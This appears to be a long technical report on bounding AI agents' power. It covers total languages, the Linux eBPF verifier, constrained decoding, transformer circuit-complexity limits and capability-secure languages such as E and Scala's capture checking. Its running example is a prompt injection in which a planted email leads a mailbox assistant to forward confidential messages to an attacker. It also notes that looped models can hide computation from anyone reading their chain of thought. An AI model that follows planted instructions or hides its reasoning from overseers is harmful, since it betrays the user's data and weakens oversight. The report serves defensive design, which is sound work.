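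A finite automaton is weaker still. It reads a text once, one symbol at a time, and its only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in. Amer and colleagues note that an automaton can check a text for banned phrases in one step per symbol, but cannot check whether brackets match when they may nest to any depth. Because an automaton is so limited, an algorithm can answer questions about everything it might do. Suppose one automaton with 100 states describes every sequence of tool calls an assistant can make, and another with 50 states describes the forbidden sequences. A checker has to explore at most 5,000 pairs of states to find out whether the assistant can make a forbidden sequence.

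### What total languages leave out

A total language cannot contain its own interpreter, at least in the usual sense. Ding and Zhang (2024), in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, give the classic proof. Suppose the language has a program u that takes the code of any program f and an input x, and returns f(x). Then the language can also express

p(x) = u(x, x) + 1

Let c be the code of p. Running p on c gives p(c) = u(c, c) + 1 = p(c) + 1, but no number equals itself plus one. An unrestricted language avoids the contradiction because p can run forever on c.

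This proof depends on representing programs as plain data, such as numbers or text. In 2016 Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg surprised specialists with a self-interpreter for a total language called F-omega. They represented programs in a typed form, and the type system can rule out the step in the proof where p feeds a program its own code. Andrej Bauer (2016), in *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, found that their definition allows a self-interpreter for practically any total language that can encode numbers and pairs. He thought his own example abused the definition and asked for a better one. Ding and Zhang show that a self-interpreter is again impossible if it receives programs as text and checks the types itself, as practical interpreters do.

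A total language cannot express its own interpreter when programs are represented as text, which is the relevant case for an agent because language models write programs as text. Someone has to write the interpreter in a more powerful language, and it becomes part of the trusted base. Turner did not consider this a serious loss, since a stronger total language can express the interpreter of a weaker one, and the proof does not rule out a language expressing its own compiler.

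Restricting a language can also make programs much longer. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that, for any computable factor fixed in advance, there is a function whose shortest program in a restricted language such as LOOP is longer than an unrestricted one by more than that factor. For example, a short unrestricted program can number all LOOP programs of up to a million characters. On input i, it runs the i-th of them on i and adds one to the result. For inputs beyond the end of the list, it returns 0. It always stops, because LOOP programs do, and its output differs from that of each program on the list for at least one input. Some LOOP program computes the same function, since a table of finitely many answers is enough, but it must have more than a million characters because it isn't on the list. Replacing "a million" with a vastly larger number that has a short description makes the gap as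 large as we like.

The function in this argument has no use except to make the table long. Turner's experience with sorting and exponentiation, where the rewritten programs were short and equally fast, is better evidence about ordinary tasks. But he chose his own examples, so the 80% is only a rough guide.

### The Linux eBPF verifier

These trade-offs arise in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Its eBPF system lets users load small programs into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic. Because a faulty program could crash or expose the whole machine, a verifier examines each one before it runs. According to *Keel* (2026), the verifier checks that the program uses memory safely, has bounded control flow and terminates on all inputs.

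The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* describes how the verifier simulates a program's instructions along each path, tracking whether each register holds a number or a memory address and which values are possible. After a test for whether a number exceeds 8, for example, it records a minimum of 9 on one branch and a maximum of 8 on the other. The verifier rejects a program that reads the 13th and 14th bytes of a network packet without first checking that the packet is long enough. To save work, it skips a path if it has already approved the same instruction under conditions at least as general.

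The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* lists the main limits on BPF programs. A program has 512 bytes of stack, which is its working memory, and can call only functions on a list for its type. The verifier explores at most one million instructions, and a program from an unprivileged user can contain at most 4,096 instructions. *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023) points out that only a program without branches could be a million instructions long, because the verifier may have to explore the same instruction on many paths.

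Early versions of the verifier rejected all loops. Debian's *verifier_loops1.c*, a file of kernel tests, now includes a loop that adds one to a register until it reaches 4, and the verifier is expected to accept it. The loop is written as an ordinary backward jump, so the verifier has to find the bound by simulating each round. Zingerman, in *bpf verifier scalar evolution progress*, explains that even modest loops can exceed the million-instruction limit when nested, and describes work on checking loops without unrolling them. Programmers can also use a helper function that repeats a block up to 2²³ (about 8 million) times. According to eBPF Docs, this loop is guaranteed to terminate, so the verifier doesn't need to check each round. The helper's loop is much like Meyer and Ritchie's, but with a ceiling on the count.

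The limits have made programs awkward to write. A developer's note on the kernel change that raised the limit, *bpf: increase complexity limit and maximum program size*, reports that adding instructions to a program sometimes made the verifier accept it, and removing code sometimes made the verifier reject it. Some applications kept cutting work from a program until the kernel would load it.

*Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) reproduced 235 verifier rejections from developers' questions, bug reports, code fixes and kernel tests. In 191 cases the program had a bug. The other 44 programs had correct source code, and developers fixed the problem in the compiler (18 cases), the environment (14) or the verifier (12). The sample includes only problems that people reported or wrote tests for, so it doesn't show what share of all valid programs the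 verifier rejects.

One reason the Linux eBPF verifier rejects safe programs is that it finds errors in code that can never run. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) describes how compilers can obscure the connection between two checks, so that the verifier explores an impossible branch and finds an error there. The standard verifier rejected all five safe test programs of this kind, and a modified version accepted all five. The two versions gave the same verdicts in 5,563 other tests, so greater precision did not visibly weaken verification in this case.

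Another remedy is to let a program come with a proof that a suspicious operation is safe. *Keel* reports that this approach lets the kernel accept thousands of safe programs it previously rejected. But it also adds a proof checker to the kernel's trusted base, and *Keel* found 13 previously unknown bugs in one such checker, some of which could let an unsafe program through.

The verifier itself has also had errors. *Heimdall* (2026) tests for nine classes of bug in programs that the verifier accepts, including patterns from known verifier vulnerabilities that break memory safety. Other bugs fall outside what the verifier is supposed to check. For example, it can confirm that a copied string fits in its destination but not where the original string ends, so the copy can leak whatever follows the original in memory. Across 115 programs, *Heimdall* found 137 places where the code did not check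 the result of a kernel function call.

### Restricting what a model can write

A designer can apply the same approach to the mailbox assistant by accepting programs only in a small language. The simplest way is to use a parser, which reads the model's finished text and rejects anything that breaks the grammar. Constrained decoding prevents such errors while the model is writing. At each step, the model gives every token a probability. The software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid program, sets the probability of all others to zero, and chooses from the rest. If the grammar requires a name from the contact list after "send to", the model cannot put an attacker's address there, however probable a planted instruction makes it. The model could still put that address in the body of the message, where the grammar allows free text.

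Constrained decoding does not remove the need for a parser. The output may reach its length limit halfway through a program, or the decoding software may have bugs, so a parser should check the text just before it reaches the interpreter. The interpreter must also read the text the same way the parser does. Neither constrained decoding nor parsing ensures that the program is a good answer to the request. If the language can't express the task, a model that can write only valid programs may write the wrong one, so the language should include a way to decline.

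Limiting each program may also fail to limit the whole system, because the agent loop can run one program after another. To keep the limit of 1,000 emails, the application has to count emails across the whole request. A tool that runs shell commands would bypass the restriction altogether, because a tiny program could pass it a script in an unrestricted language. The kernel's developers face the same issue with the functions that eBPF programs can call. According to the documentation, they should think through the safety of each function before making it available.

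Restricting the language a model writes in does not limit the computation inside the network. The model can compute whom to deceive and what to write before it outputs a one-line program, and the parser checks only that line.

### Harmless programs and practical bounds

Guaranteeing that programs terminate does little to prevent harm, since a program that forwards one confidential message stops almost at once. This is why the proposal by Melo and colleagues to make AI systems halt still needs a separate judge of harm. Termination does guarantee that a trial run with a dummy send function will finish, but the result is reliable only if the data stays the same until the real run. Most of the protection comes from the language's other restrictions. If programs can send only to names on the contact list, no program can send mail elsewhere, whether or not it terminates. Scala's safe mode similarly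 restricts what programs can reach without requiring them to stop.

A guarantee that a program terminates has practical value only if the bound on its running time is small enough for the task. A loop of 2⁶⁴ steps would take almost 600 years at a billion steps per second. Meyer and Ritchie wrote that if a program's running time has no better bound than f₇, it might as well contain an infinite loop, because for inputs above two it would not finish within the lifetime of the Milky Way. Even small bounds can become too large when loops are nested, because the bounds multiply. Two nested loops of 2²³ steps each allow 2⁴⁶ steps, or about 20 hours at a billion per second, and a third level takes the total past 2⁶⁴.

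For the mailbox, the number of emails matters more than the number of steps. A monitor could stop a program in any language after its thousandth email, so a designer doesn't need a total language to enforce that limit. But the monitor might stop the open-ended program after it had informed only some colleagues. For the loop of 20 rounds, the checker can calculate the maximum number of emails before the first one goes out, and request a different program if that is too high.

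## Proofs about what a transformer can compute

A transformer has the same number of layers however long its input is, which limits the computation inside it. Theorists have worked out what follows from this by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, a much older model of computation. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results.

### Boolean circuits

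A Boolean circuit is a set of gates connected by wires that never lead back to an earlier gate. Each gate takes in bits and outputs one bit. A NOT gate reverses its input, an AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if any of them is. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is also the number of steps that must happen in sequence.

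A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem whose inputs vary in length needs a family of circuits, one for each length n. If the circuits can be chosen arbitrarily, such families are unrealistically powerful. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a family whose nth circuit has the answer to "does the nth Turing machine halt?" built in, although no algorithm can compute all these answers. Theorists therefore usually require that one simple algorithm can construct every circuit in the family.

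Three classes of problems matter most here:

- AC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with NOT, AND and OR gates. Constant depth means that the depth does not grow with n, and polynomial size means that the number of gates is at most some fixed power of n. A gate may have any number of inputs.
- TC0 is defined in the same way but also allows majority gates.
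- P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps.

Checking whether two email addresses are identical is in AC0. The circuit compares all pairs of corresponding bits at the same time, and one AND gate combines the results. Work by Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser in 1984 implies that finding the majority of n bits is not in AC0. TC0 is therefore strictly larger than AC0. P contains TC0, but Kolaitis and Sengupta list whether the two are equal as an open question.

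### From layers to gates

A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers that represents the token and, usually, its position. Each layer then updates these lists in two stages. In the attention stage, the layer scores every token's relevance to the one being updated, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average numbers from all the tokens. In the feed-forward stage, a small network processes each token's numbers separately.

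We can study what such a model can compute by replacing each operation with a piece of circuit. Suppose each number has about log n bits, where n is the number of tokens. That is enough to give every token its own position number. For a million tokens, each number needs about 20 bits.

1. A score depends on the numbers of only two tokens, so on c × log₂ n bits for some constant c. These bits have only n^c possible values. A circuit can have one AND gate to recognise each value and an OR gate to collect those for which a given bit of the answer is 1. This takes constant depth and polynomial size, and the circuit can compute all the scores at once.
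2. The weighted average depends on all n tokens, so a list of every possible input would be exponentially long. The circuit has to add n numbers by some other method, and for this it uses majority gates.
3. The feed-forward stage handles one token at a time, so the method for scores works again.
4. If one layer takes depth c′, then L layers take depth c′ × L. Neither number depends on n, so the whole circuit has constant depth.

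AND, OR and NOT gates cannot replace the majority gates in the second step. If the layer gives equal weight to every bit of its input, the average is above one half exactly when most of the bits are 1s. This single layer therefore computes majority, which is outside AC0. Majority gates are also sufficient. With some of its inputs fixed at 0 or 1, a majority gate can test whether at least k of n bits are 1s. A row of such gates, one for each k, counts the 1s in a single step, and a few rounds of counting can add n numbers.

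If the number of bits stays constant as the input grows, the layer can no longer take this average. A weight of 1/n eventually rounds to zero, and a running total stops growing when each addition is too small to register. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) uses a small number format in which 4 + 5 gives 8 because it has no 9. In any fixed format, when numbers are added in increasing order, repeats of a value beyond some maximum count don't change the total, and AC0 circuits can count up to a fixed maximum.

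Without a chain of thought, constant precision keeps a transformer within AC0 and logarithmic precision keeps it within TC0. A variant in which attention selects a single token instead of averaging stays within AC0 at any precision. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that the first two bounds are essentially tight, since transformers can solve every problem in these classes if the lists of numbers may also grow longer with the input.

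### Five shifts and a thousand swaps

Sorting is in TC0, even though it looks like a long task. A circuit can find every item's place in the sorted list at once by counting how many other items are smaller. Multiplication is in TC0 too. Schoolbook multiplication makes one shifted copy of the first number for each 1 in the second, then adds the copies, and threshold circuits can add them all together.

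Suppose five colleagues cover five shifts, and each email in a long thread reassigns the shifts among them. The mailbox assistant has to work out who covers Friday after the last email. Each email describes a permutation, and the answer comes from composing them all in order. If Ann, Ben and Cat have the first three shifts, swapping the first two and then the last two of the three gives Ben, Cat, Ann. Making the same swaps in the opposite order gives Cat, Ann, Ben, so counting the emails of each kind is not enough.

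A circuit can combine the emails in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thread of 1,024 emails takes ten rounds, and one of a million takes 20, so the circuit's depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of emails. This places the problem in NC1, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve in logarithmic depth when each gate has a limited number of inputs.

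David Barrington proved in 1986 that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. If a TC0 circuit family could do it, TC0 would contain all of NC1, and most theorists believe it does not. The proof does not work for four objects, because their permutations have a simpler structure, and TC0 circuits can compose them.

The problem is hard for a transformer because a transformer's depth is fixed. A finite automaton with 120 states, one for each arrangement of five people, solves it by reading the emails in order. But TC0 circuits can multiply numbers of arbitrary length, which no finite automaton can do. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, point out that following characters through a story, analysing chess moves and working out what a piece of code does all involve the same kind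 of tracking.

### What chain of thought adds

The problem becomes easy if the assistant is allowed to write intermediate text. After each email, it writes down the current arrangement of shifts, so it needs only that line and the next email's permutation to work out the new arrangement. Each token it writes gives it another pass through all the layers.

The same method can reproduce any computation. A Turing machine consists of a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape divided into cells. At each step it reads one cell, and its rule for that symbol determines what to write there, which way to move and which state to enter. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the first Turing-completeness proof, by Jorge Pérez and colleagues, has a transformer generate one token for each step, recording the new state, the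 symbol written and the movement. The model has no tape, so it must work out from its earlier tokens which symbol the machine would read next. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how:

1. Add up all the past movements to find the machine's current position.
2. Find the most recent step at which the machine was in the same position.
3. Read which symbol it wrote there.

Attention suits these tasks because it can sum over all earlier tokens and look up a single one. How much a transformer can compute this way depends on the number of intermediate tokens. In the results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect, "averaging" attention divides the weight equally among the tokens with the highest score. Softmax attention, which deployed models use, gives every token some weight, but gives far more to tokens with higher scores.

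| Intermediate tokens | Attention | Bits per number | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Averaging or softmax | Constant | Only those in AC0 |
| None | Averaging or softmax | About log n | Only those in TC0 |
| About log n | Softmax | About log n | Only those in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Averaging | About log n | Only those solvable in about n² steps |
| Polynomial in n | Averaging | About log n | Exactly those in P |
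| Unlimited | Softmax | About log n | All that any computer can solve |

A short chain of thought, such as 20 intermediate tokens for an input of a million tokens, therefore leaves the model in TC0, although it may still help a particular model in practice.

A transformer that generates polynomially many tokens can solve exactly the problems in P. A computer can calculate each token in polynomial time, and therefore all of them in polynomial time, so the transformer cannot go beyond P. It can solve every problem in P because simulating an algorithm takes about one token per step. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved this second part for a slightly modified transformer, with changes to which tokens attention can see and how the network rescales its numbers.

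Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that transformers with softmax attention can be Turing-complete, which had been an open problem. The proof uses C-RASP, a small formal language based on counting tokens, extended with a chain of thought. Without position information, the extended language can express every computation on inputs made of a single repeated symbol, but not on arbitrary text. Adding relative positional encoding, which lets attention depend on the distance between two tokens, makes it Turing-complete for arbitrary text.

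Some transformers are not universal even when they can write unlimited text. Ahvonen and colleagues study encoder–decoder transformers, which read the input in one part and write the output in another, with fixed precision and no position information. If such a model never stops writing, it eventually repeats a loop in which no token appears twice. Whether it accepts an input depends only on how many times each token occurs in the input, counted up to a fixed maximum. It can recognise that a text contains exactly five *a*s, but not that it contains more *a*s than *b*s.

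This restriction is fully architectural, since no training could remove it. It is also too severe for a mailbox assistant, which could not tell "Ann reports to Ben" from "Ben reports to Ann".

### Padding and looping

Two modifications let a transformer do more computation without producing readable intermediate text. A *padded* transformer receives filler symbols, such as dots, after the input, which give it more positions to work in. A *looped* transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it outputs a token.

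Padding a transformer with filler symbols adds parallel work but no depth. Attention compares tokens in pairs, so a layer processing n tokens can do work proportional to n² but not n³, whereas the circuits in TC0 may have any polynomial size. Padding removes this mismatch. Svete and colleagues prove that, with polynomially many filler symbols, transformers with constant precision solve exactly the problems in AC0, and those with logarithmic precision solve exactly the problems in TC0. Changing the type of attention, increasing the width or raising the precision further makes no difference, provided each position has enough bits to identify it. A model that fills its output with meaningless dots could do more at once, but on these assumptions it could not follow a longer sequence of dependent steps.

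Looping a transformer's layers adds depth. If the number of repetitions grows in proportion to log n, a padded transformer with logarithmic precision matches threshold circuits of logarithmic depth, which is enough to compose the permutations. With (log n)² repetitions, it matches circuits whose depth grows at that rate, and the same pattern holds for higher powers. All of these circuits solve only problems that have very fast parallel algorithms. Most theorists believe that P also contains problems without such algorithms, which a transformer could solve by generating polynomially many tokens but not by this much looping.

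Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, combine looping with chain of thought. Their transformer runs its block L times per token and carries out one step of a simulated machine each time, so it writes only every Lth state. A simulation that takes a million tokens without looping takes 10,000 when L is 100, and it needs a context window only a hundredth as long. The learned weights stay the same size however large L or the input becomes. The simulated machine must have enough memory relative to L, and the construction assumes that the model's internal cache already holds the right values. Zhou and Lu do not prove that a model could produce those values by reading a prompt.

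They show that the length of a chain of thought need not reflect how much sequential computation the model did. Someone who relies on reading the intermediate text therefore also has to know whether the model is looped. They also conjecture that a looped model might be hard to train, because ordinary training on text gives no direct feedback about the unwritten steps, but they ran no experiments to test this.

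### How much rests on conjecture

A transformer with logarithmic precision and no chain of thought provably cannot solve any problem outside TC0. The claim that it cannot compose permutations of five objects also depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. If the two classes are equal, some transformer of fixed depth might compose such permutations without a chain of thought.

Some limits have been proved without relying on a conjecture. A transformer with constant precision cannot compute majority on inputs of every length. Every problem in TC0 can be solved with a logarithmic amount of memory, and a theorem from the 1960s shows that a computer with polynomial memory can solve strictly more problems. Determining the winner from every Hex position on boards of every size is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory, so a transformer without a chain of thought cannot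 do it.

Proving more than this is difficult because a proof must rule out every possible circuit. In 1997 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that, under a cryptographic assumption, the main methods that work against AC0 cannot work against TC0. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes the same difficulty for the question of whether P equals NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. A proof that they differ would have to show, among other things, that no set of neural-network weights solves such problems efficiently.

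These questions may not stay open for long, because AI systems settled many old problems in complexity theory in autumn 2026. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) discusses proofs by OpenAI and Anthropic that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. He was especially surprised that AI could prove lower bounds, which are also needed to separate TC0 from NC1. As of 7 October, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) listed 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, with no heading about TC0 and NC1.

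*OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture that the logic puzzle 3SAT takes exponential time to solve. Researchers had long used the hypothesis as evidence that other problems are hard. The result does not bear directly on TC0, but it is a reason not to treat a conjecture as a security guarantee because most theorists believe it.

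### Finite networks and trained networks

Even a proof that TC0 and NC1 differ would establish little about a particular model. The classes concern inputs that grow without limit, while a real model has a maximum context length. For any fixed length, some circuit composes the permutations, and a large enough network can compute the same function.

The restriction is weak in practice. Composing a million permutations in pairs takes 20 rounds. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 96 layers, more than four for each round. These theorems don't rule out such a network doing the whole calculation in one pass. They only imply, if the conjecture is true, that a network of fixed depth must fail at some length, which may be far beyond any context window. A useful limit for a real model needs actual numbers for its depth, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate with opaque serial depth.

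A network that could do a calculation might still never learn to do it. The proofs that transformers can simulate Turing machines use weights chosen by hand, whereas training finds weights by making many small adjustments. Huang and colleagues analyse training for a one-layer transformer with no position information, whose task is to track a state through a series of changes and write out each intermediate state. They prove that the model learns to do this on short problems, including the permutation problem, which is outside TC0 if the conjecture holds.

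The kind of change determines how far the skill extends beyond the training length. In one version of the task, exactly one action leads from any given state to any other, as when turning a dial. Models trained on short sequences of these actions also solved much longer ones. In the other version, the model follows one of five objects through permutations. Of the 120 permutations, 24 move a given object to a given place, so attention spreads over the many parts of the text that look relevant. The model then succeeds only up to a constant multiple of the training length. Repeatedly training it on its own solutions overcomes this limit, because each round doubles the length it can handle.

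An upper bound on what a network can express, such as TC0, applies to every possible setting of the weights, so it holds however the network is trained. A failure to learn something the network can express is not an architectural limit, and the self-training result shows how more training can remove such a failure.

### From the network to the system

Forwarding a message to an attacker mostly requires copying, which is possible even within AC0. To continue a half-written address, the model can compare its last few tokens with every position in the planted email at once, then output the token that follows the match. Checking whether two addresses are identical uses the same kind of parallel comparison.

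Even for harms that need a long sequential calculation, tools can make up for a shallow network. Suppose a network can do nothing more than look up an entry in a short table, but the agent loop gives it a file that it can read and write one cell at a time. The network can then act as the control unit of a Turing machine:

1. It calls the reading tool to get the symbol in the current cell.
2. It looks up the rule for that symbol and the current state, which is in its last message.
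3. It calls the writing tool with the new symbol, then writes down the new state and the next cell's address.

In 1996, Yurii Rogozhin described a machine with four states and six symbols that can carry out any computation, given a suitable tape. It needs at most 24 rules. A network can look up these rules while a tool reads and writes a file that serves as the tape. With unlimited storage and rounds, this system can compute anything computable, even though each pass of the network does no more than a lookup. The addresses get longer as the file grows, but the network can write them one digit at a time, or the tool can keep track of the position.

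A tool that runs code makes this much easier. The assistant can write a short program that applies the swaps in order to work out who covers Friday, and an ordinary processor does the sequential work. Even if the tool accepts only a total language, each program could run a machine for a thousand steps and save its state so that the next program can continue from there.

A designer who wants to bound the whole system's computation must therefore also limit the loop by capping the number of tokens, the number of tool calls and each call's running time. A monitor with access to the messages and tool calls may be unable to interpret the calculation, because a simulated machine's states look like arbitrary symbols, but it can still count the steps and stop the loop.

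## What capability-secure languages guarantee

In a capability-secure language, a program can act on something only if it holds an unforgeable reference to it. Designers can use this to limit which tools and data a program can reach. Such limits can help prevent a harmful email, which a cap on an agent's steps does little to stop because sending one takes only one tool call. The idea of controlling access through references dates from the 1960s, and an accident with a billing file in the 1970s shows why it is useful.

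### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could use a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there, and the billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the output replaced the billing records.

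Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. It has rights from two sources, the user and its own installation, and cannot specify which to use for a particular file. Checking file names would not have solved the problem. Refusing every name in the compiler's directory could have blocked users with good reason to write there, and a list of sensitive files would have needed updating with each addition. Tymshare introduced a system call that let a program choose between its two sets of rights, but some applications soon needed more than two, and by Hardy's last count the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

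In Hardy's solution, the user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. The compiler uses that capability to write the output and its own capability to write to the statistics file. A user without access to the billing file has no capability for that file to give the compiler.

The mailbox assistant is also a deputy, because it acts with the user's rights while reading text from strangers. A stranger can name a confidential message and an outside address in an email, much as the Tymshare customer named the billing file.

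### Access lists and capabilities

Most operating systems use access lists, which record who may use each file. In 1966, Dennis and Van Horn proposed instead giving each computation a list of capabilities. Each capability points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and specifies whether the computation may read, write or execute it. A program refers to an object by the position of its capability in the list. The supervisor, the trusted core of the system, maintains the list, so a program cannot refer to an object that is missing from it.

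Access lists and capabilities work differently, though they can look equivalent in a table of permissions. If the table has a row for each program and a column for each resource, an access list is a column and a capability list is a row. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue that this describes permissions at only one moment and omits the rules by which they change. The table also doesn't show how programs name resources. With access lists, a program can name any file, and the system then checks whether the program's user has permission. Miller and colleagues call this *ambient authority*, meaning rights that a program exercises without selecting them. A capability both names the resource and grants access to it, so a program has to select the right it uses.

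Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, illustrate the difference with two Unix commands that copy a file:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

The first command passes two file names to `cp`. Because `cp` has to open whichever files the user names, it needs the user's rights over all of them. In the second command, the shell opens both files and passes the open connections to `cat`. Unix still runs `cat` with all the user's rights, but `cat` needs access only to those two files for this job.

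### The object-capability model

Miller's *Robust Composition* (2006), a doctoral dissertation, develops the idea for programs made of objects, which combine data with code and interact by sending each other messages. An object can send a message only to an object that it holds a reference to. There are four ways for it to get a reference:

- **Initial conditions:** it already held the reference when the system started.
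- **Parenthood:** it created the other object.
- **Endowment:** its creator held the reference and included it when creating the object.
- **Introduction:** an object with references to both of them passed one to the other in a message.

In a capability-secure language, all new access derives from existing access. If no chain of references connects two groups of objects, they can never become connected, whatever their code does. A reviewer can confirm that the groups are isolated by tracing references, without predicting how any program will behave.

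A capability-secure language must let code reach an object only through a capability. C++ fails because a program can turn a number into a memory address and so reach objects that nobody gave it. Java fails because objects can communicate through static variables, which are shared across the program and can change. Joe-E, a subset of Java, allows static variables only if they and their contents cannot change. E, the language used for the examples in Miller's dissertation, follows the object-capability model throughout. Wyvern applies capabilities to modules, the units into which programmers divide large programs.

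This protection does not cover numbers or text. Miller notes that an object can obtain any number it can compute, even someone's private key. An attacker's email address is also data, so the assistant can read it in a planted instruction, but it needs a capability to send anything there.

### A sender for one recipient

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the Project X emails to go to the manager. The application has a general `mailer` that can write to anyone. It keeps this to itself and makes a weaker object:

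```
make_sender(mailer, recipient):
    open = true
    sender = object with send(subject, text):
        if open: mailer.send(recipient, subject, text)
        otherwise: refuse
    switch = object with close():
        open = false
    return sender, switch
```

The application calls this function with the manager's address, keeps `switch`, and gives `sender` to the program that the model wrote, along with the text of the Project X emails. If the language enforces the object-capability rules and `send` returns only a confirmation or an error, the program can do the following:

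- send the manager any text, including every Project X email in full, as often as it likes until the application closes the sender;
- find out whether each attempt succeeded;
- compute with the text it has and create new objects;
- pass `sender` to those objects, or to any other object it can reach.

Suppose a program receives one email and a function that sends mail to a single address, and someone else holds a switch that turns the function off. The program cannot open other emails, write to another address or turn the function back on. The function allows less than the general mailer does, which capability programmers call attenuation, and the switch makes the access revocable. The program keeps its reference to a forwarding object, but the reference becomes useless once that object stops forwarding. This also cuts off anyone to whom the program passed the reference. David Redell described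 the method in 1974. Miller and colleagues use it to answer critics who had argued that capabilities cannot be revocable because nobody can take a reference back from its holder.

What the program can reach depends on details of the interface. If `send` returned an object for the sent message, with an operation to forward it, the program could forward the summary to anyone. If the mailer did not check the subject for line breaks, a program might add a line that the mail server treats as another recipient. The code of `make_sender` and of the mailer is therefore part of the trusted base. In *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*, Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017) verify common patterns of this kind against unknown code and use the proof assistant Coq to check all the results.

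### Capabilities in types

In E, a reviewer has to trace a function's references to learn what it can reach. Scala 3, a general-purpose language, can record what a function can reach in the function's type, using an extension called capture checking. According to Scala's *Tracked Capabilities Overview*, the extension is still experimental, but its developers expect it to become stable soon.

A type in this system can carry a *capture set*, which lists the capabilities that a value may use. A function of type `String ->{sender} Unit` takes text, returns no useful result and may use `sender` but no other capability. A function of type `String -> String`, which has no capture set, is *pure* and cannot hold any capability. A function of type `String => String` may use any capability. The compiler works out most capture sets and rejects a program that uses capabilities its types don't allow.

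Pham, Bračevac and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)*, give an example with a network and a file system, which is easy to adapt to mail:

```
def run(task: () ->{sender} Unit) = task()

run(() => sender.send("Salaries", files.read("salaries")))
```

The function passed to `run` uses both `sender` and `files`, but `run` accepts only functions limited to `sender`, so the compiler rejects the call before the program runs. The compiler also tracks capabilities wrapped in other objects. If a logger writes to a file, the logger's type includes the file, and any function that uses the logger counts as using the file.

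Capture sets can also limit how long a program keeps a capability. Scala's *Capture Checking Basics* describes a function that opens a log file, passes it to an operation, closes it and returns the operation's result. Without capture checking, the operation could return a function that tries to write to the file after it has closed. With capture checking, the returned function's type would have to mention the variable that holds the file. That variable doesn't exist outside the operation, so the result has no valid type and the compiler reports an error. For the same reason, a program cannot save such a function in a variable outside the operation. The compiler also rejects a lazy list, which computes its items only when they are needed, if computing them writes to the file. It accepts an ordinary list because all the items are computed before the operation ends.

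Older capability languages rule out global capabilities, because any code could use them. Scala allows them, because a function that uses one has to declare it in its type. Programmers therefore don't have to pass every capability through a long chain of functions.

Ordinary Scala also has features that would let a program evade these checks. Scala's *Safe Mode* describes a restricted version of the language for code written by AI agents and other code that nobody reviews. It forbids unchecked type casts and pattern matches, which could make the compiler treat a function that uses the mailer as a pure one. It also forbids annotations that silence the compiler's checks, a library module of deliberately unsafe operations, and reflection, which lets a running program inspect and call code in ways the compiler did not check. Capture checking must be on, including for changes to stored data, and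 a program may use a global object only if that object is safe.

A programmer can mark a library module `@assumeSafe`, which makes it available to safe-mode programs without subjecting it to these rules. Scala's documentation gives the example of a mailer that asks the user to confirm each message and then calls an ordinary, unsafe mailer. The compiler doesn't check that the module asks, so whoever adds the mark has to verify this, informally or with a proof.

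Safe mode also does not prevent exceptions, the errors that interrupt a program. A program can leak information it has read by raising an exception only in certain cases. Operations as common as division can raise exceptions, so Scala's developers considered it impractical to track them all in types. The caller can instead catch any exception from untrusted code and turn it into an ordinary value.

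### What the proofs cover

Researchers have proved the rules of capture checking correct for small model languages with only the features relevant to the proof. *What's in the Box* (2025) presents one such language, System Capless. The proof assistant Lean 4 has checked the proofs that well-typed Capless programs behave as their types require and that capabilities stay within their scope. The translation into Capless from a language closer to the one programmers write has only a pencil-and-paper proof.

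Earlier proofs about capture checking were syntactic, meaning they followed a program step by step and showed that its types stayed consistent. In *System Capybara*, Xu, Bračevac and colleagues (2026) instead define a capture set by the memory locations a program may read, write or consume as it runs. They then prove in Lean 4 that a well-typed program in their core language accesses only those locations, which is closer to what a security argument needs. It follows that code with read-only access cannot change anything, and that parallel parts of a program cannot interfere by writing to the same data. Pham and colleagues have a Lean 4 proof for a core language that can also refer to kinds of capabilities, for example to exclude every capability tied to a single thread.

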